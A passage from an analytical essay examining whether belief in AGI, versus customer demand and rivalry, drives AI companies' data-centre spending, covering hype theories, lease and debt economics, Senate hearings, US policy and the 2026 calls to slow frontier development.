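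Companies' response to the 1999 edition of the roadmap helps to separate these explanations. That edition called for a return to a longer cycle, but companies ignored it and introduced the next generation in 2001, only two years after the previous one. The official timetable evidently didn't control them, though they may still have been acting on an expectation that their rivals wouldn't wait.

Expectations couldn't overcome every technical problem either. Few companies had believed in Moore's law more firmly than Intel, but its 10-nanometre manufacturing process, planned for about 2016, did not produce chips in volume until 2019.

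Through the roadmap, fiercely competing chip makers negotiated shared research targets for more than 20 years. A 1984 American law helped by partly exempting research consortia from competition law, and AI companies that wanted to agree on a slower pace would need similar protection. But the chip makers mostly coordinated to go faster, and ignored at least one call to slow down, so AI companies would also need a way to check that everyone was keeping to the agreement.

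### Promises without dates

Moore's law gave engineers a numerical target and a date for reaching it. The promise of AGI is much vaguer, and researchers disagree about whether vagueness helps attract investment. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks it does. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints people. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can check the promise now, and it can attract money for much longer. *Dual dynamics of promises, and waiting games around emerging nanotechnologies* found nearly the opposite in nanotechnology. Open-ended promises impressed policymakers, but companies were reluctant to invest because nobody had established what customers would want, and each company waited for the others to invest first.

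AI companies seem to have avoided this waiting game because they had a specific promise for engineers as well as the vague promise of AGI for investors. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that language models improve predictably with more data, more computing power and larger size, so engineers knew what to buy next.

Belsunces Gonçalves attributes deep hype largely to venture capital, which depends on a few enormous successes. A venture fund can back companies that will probably fail. If it puts $10 million into each of 20 companies and loses everything on 19, a fiftyfold return on the last still gives it two and a half times its money. This explains OpenAI's early commercial investors better than it explains Amazon or Alphabet, which build data centres mainly with their own earnings and borrowed money. The theory is also hard to test,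 because AGI counts as hype if it never arrives, and if it does, the theory's supporters can say that hype helped to create it.

### The fear of spending too little

Large companies have a different reason to spend ahead of demand. In the second quarter of 2024, Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13.2 billion on data centres, servers and other capital investments, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier. When an analyst asked whether the company might be building too much, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing" (Fierce Network, 2024).

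Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the same argument about larger sums in September 2025. According to Molla's *Zuckerberg*, he thought it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble, but considered wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars a smaller risk than building too slowly and missing superintelligence. According to Fortune (2025), Meta had committed at least $600 billion to data centres and its other American operations through 2028.

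A simple calculation shows how little belief this reasoning requires. Suppose that extra data centres would waste an amount *C* if nobody needed them, and that not having them would cost *L* if they turned out to be essential. If the probability that they are essential is *p*, building them is the better bet when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If *C* is $200 billion and *L* is $2 trillion, a company should build when *p* is above about 9%. An executive can therefore spend as if superintelligence were certain while thinking it probably won't arrive soon.

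Ideology could still matter through *L*, the loss from arriving late. Someone who expects AI to bring gradual improvements might estimate that loss at $200 billion, and would then need a 50% chance before building. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the economy would estimate it far higher. The loss is also smaller if rivals are late too, so Zuckerberg's argument would be weaker if he expected other companies to slow down.

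Investors have sometimes rewarded the spending. In *Zuckerberg*, Keegan writes that Meta's share price jumped in 2025 when the company announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and concludes that the market feared too little spending more than too much. A quick jump is weak evidence for that conclusion, and investors could change their minds. In October 2025, Meta's shares fell by about 11% in a day after it forecast still higher spending, although it had also reported a large tax charge.

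Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026). By October 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Microsoft about $170 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Fortune, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, October 2026). These plans total as much as $740 billion, 80% more than the four companies spent in 2025.

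### Leases and loans

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI.

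Contracts like these can outlast the beliefs that led companies to sign them. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion a year to lease and $400 million a year to run. Before signing the lease, a company needs to expect at least $1.4 billion a year in revenue. Once it has signed, it has to pay the $1 billion whatever happens, so it should keep the data centre open as long as revenue is above $400 million. A forecast that proves badly wrong can therefore keep computers running for decades. This is one way a technology gains the momentum that Hughes described.

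A company that agreed to stop training stronger models could still use the same data centre to serve existing models to customers. The contracts become an obstacle to a halt only if the company needs better models to earn enough to pay what it owes under those contracts. That is likely if it signed them expecting much better models.

Debt adds to the pressure. *After AI*, an essay by Cédric Durand on the New Left Review site, argues that the industry's finances are unsound. It describes a shift from funding AI with profits and share sales to borrowing, often through loans on which companies pay only interest for five to seven years and then borrow again to repay the original sum. Chips and other computing equipment make up almost three quarters of a data centre's cost, and the chips may be nearly worthless after five years. A company that borrowed $10 billion to build one might then own a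 building and power supply worth $2.5 billion and still owe the full $10 billion. It could borrow again only if a lender still believed in AI's future or if it had other income to offer as security.

The same essay describes how Meta arranged funding for a $30 billion data centre in Louisiana. A joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl owns it, bondholders provide most of the money, and Meta leases it. Durand thinks Meta wanted protection in case superintelligence never arrives. If so, Meta is more cautious in its contracts than Zuckerberg is in interviews, which is a good reason to judge a company's beliefs by who would bear its losses.

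The chips' short lives also limit how long commitments can sustain the boom. A railway company that went bankrupt in the nineteenth century left tracks that others could use for decades. But if chips last about five years and companies stop buying them, roughly a fifth of the computing power disappears each year. AI therefore depends on continued investment, so a loss of confidence could slow AI more than it slowed the spread of railways.

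Governments may protect the boom because they fear what would happen to the economy without it. Wray (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes 40% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025 to AI. Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates a much smaller effect, with data centre construction raising American output by about 0.3% so far, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom. He finds the effect of construction small because most of the money buys imports. If Furman is right, the direct loss from halting construction would be modest, though a stock market crash could hurt the economy more than the boom helped it.

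### Senators and the genie

Belief could also speed up AI by discouraging laws that would slow it. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for such beliefs in six hearings on AI oversight held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, and the largest group came from the technology industry. Leach then labelled passages of one to six lines from about 15 hours of testimony and grouped them into themes.

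Three themes stood out: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it under light, "American" regulation. Leach argues that industry witnesses introduced these ideas and senators repeated them, often without the original qualifications. Altman, for example, told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, included curing cancer in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses".

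Blumenthal also dismissed the idea of a pause. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, comparing AI to a gold rush with no rules and very few law enforcers. Yet he chaired a subcommittee that was considering what the rules should be. If enough legislators believe that no law will pass, they won't spend time on one, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling.

Leach concludes that Blumenthal's belief that AI progress was inevitable kept him from considering laws to slow it. But in September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models. Congress did not adopt the plan, though a regulator with the power to refuse licences could have slowed development considerably.

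The order of the hearings also weakens the claim that senators learned from the industry to see AI progress as inevitable. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia, who said that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker, who used "the same metaphor". But Booker spoke at the first hearing, and Dally did not appear until the third. Booker may have heard the metaphor from someone else in the industry, but people have long used it about technology.

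Another witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Yet Russell had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, which shows that someone can expect enormous benefits from AI and still want to slow its development.

The transcripts can't show whether different witnesses would have produced different laws. Congress has also failed for many years to pass a general privacy law, which suggests it can leave an industry alone without believing the industry is unstoppable. Leach's best point is that the witnesses treated AI as inevitable but also as so fragile that strict rules might stifle it. Both can be true if strict rules would only drive AI to other countries, but then laws can at least slow it in the countries that pass them.

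### Winning the race

The Trump administration has mostly used the language of a race. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Vance thought that AI progress was good and that stopping it would be dangerous, but his worry that governments could stop it is almost the opposite of the claim that progress is inevitable.

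The White House's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 and began from the judgement that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that, by late August 2026, the administration had completed public administrative work on 7 of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Another 9 were in progress, and there was no public evidence about the remaining 33.

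Most of this work was guidance, funding offers, task forces and similar paperwork. The Wilson Center found no completed data centres, new electricity supply or shorter permit times that it could attribute to the plan. The race rhetoric therefore seems to have done little so far to speed up construction directly. Private companies were already building as fast as they could get power and equipment.

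The administration may have had more effect by opposing rules. An executive order in December 2025 set up a process to identify state AI laws the administration might challenge, and linked the review to federal grants. In January 2026, the Department of Justice created a task force to fight such laws in court. In March, the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws. It's hard to measure how much dropping a state bill speeds up AI development, particularly since many state bills concern how people use AI rather than how capable it becomes.

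The industry has put money behind the same cause. In August 2025, a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger rules. Donors on both sides evidently think laws can affect how AI develops.

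In 2026, belief in AI's power also began to produce restrictions. The Wilson Center reports, citing people involved in the discussions, that Anthropic's leaders told the White House in March that their new system was an "unstoppable weapon". The June export controls came after some of Anthropic's partners had found ways around its safeguards. An official who expects AI to be extremely powerful has reason both to hurry its development and to keep control of it. The government has done both, so belief in AI's power does not by itself determine whether policy speeds up AI development.

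### The boom without the ideology

The boom may need no special explanation, because companies usually invest more in products that sell well and keep improving. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's revenue was 24% higher than a year earlier, and its cloud revenue was 82% higher. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) attributed the cloud growth to strong demand for AI. A company with sales like these would build data centres even if its executives had no beliefs about superintelligence.

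However, some of the revenue comes from the boom itself. Suppose investors give an AI company $10 billion and it spends it all on renting computers from a cloud company. The cloud company can correctly report $10 billion in sales, but the money came from people who believed in AI's future rather than people who used AI. The New Left Review essay gives the example of OpenAI, which was spending almost twice its income on Microsoft's cloud service. Nvidia also planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. Sales to hospitals, banks and households are better evidence of demand because these customers pay with income from other sources.

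Such customers would have to pay a great deal. The essay cites a JP Morgan estimate that AI providers need about $650 billion a year in revenue, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on their expected investment, or about $35 a month from every iPhone user in the world. That sum is possible if AI can do a large share of office work, but AI would have to become more useful than it is now, so even a company that cares only about returns has to rely on a forecast.

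Some evidence supports the forecast. When ARC Prize launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard version, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Investors who saw that improvement didn't need an ideology to expect more. The improvement also counts against the idea that AGI's promises are impossible to check, since people can test many of the steps along the way.

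Progress also depends less on money than the spending figures suggest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the recent gains in capability have come from better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year.

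These figures allow a rough estimate of how much belief could affect the pace of AI progress. Suppose that each year spending on computing for new models rises by 80%, like the four companies' capital spending, and algorithms become six times as efficient. Effective computing power then grows by a factor of 1.8 × 6, or 10.8, a year. If investors lost their enthusiasm and spending stayed level, effective computing power would still grow sixfold a year. A gain that now takes 12 months would take about 16.

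That is a real delay but not a halt, and the estimate assumes that *all* the growth in spending comes from belief. But researchers need computers to test new algorithms, so a long freeze in spending would slow algorithmic progress too. A crash that made companies cut their research budgets would have a much larger effect than a freeze. The estimate also leaves out improvements in chips, which would reduce the effect of losing new spending.

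Rivalry between states could also keep the boom going. Chinese companies build frontier AI under a government that rejects Andreessen's free-market politics, so building it can't require his kind of techno-optimism. China's leaders have their own faith in technological progress, but a government without such faith might still build AI if it feared a rival's AI. That fear is also a belief, and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Americans had exaggerated the race, but a government can worry about falling behind without believing that AI progress is inevitable.

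### Spending after the story changes

Returns and beliefs usually rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate except when the two diverge. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had been cheap to train, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Many investors briefly doubted that AI would need so many expensive chips. Yet the four largest spenders invested far more in 2025 than in 2024. Their plans evidently didn't depend on that week's stock market, although their executives may have kept believing in scale when other people stopped.

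Comparing companies is another way to separate the effect of belief from that of customer demand. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent computing power to other businesses, so they can see demand in their order books. Meta earns most of its money from advertising. AI can make the advertising more effective, but Meta has less direct evidence that customers want as much computing power as it is building. If belief affects spending at any of the four companies, it should matter most at Meta, which still accounts for about a fifth of their planned spending in 2026.

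The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 changed the story more sharply than DeepSeek did. Leaders of several frontier companies stopped saying that AI should advance as fast as possible, but companies didn't visibly cut their investment. In late October, the five companies had more than $3 trillion in commitments, and Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

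This is some evidence that executives' rhetoric doesn't control investment, but it is weaker than it looks. Many of those commitments must date from before September, and a company can't cancel a long lease in response to an essay by Amodei. Of the four biggest spenders, only Alphabet had a leading AI executive, Hassabis, among those who endorsed the call. Pacing would also limit how quickly companies improve their models, not how many customers they serve, so an investor could support it and still expect every data centre to fill up.

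Contracts signed after September will therefore be more informative than the total. If companies order fewer chips for 2027 while their customers keep buying more AI, the change in expectations will probably have mattered. If orders keep growing about as fast as what hospitals, banks and households pay for AI, customer demand is the better explanation. If orders grow much faster than those payments at companies whose leaders say they want to slow down, that would suggest each company still expects its rivals to keep building, much as chip makers did when they ignored the roadmap in 2001.
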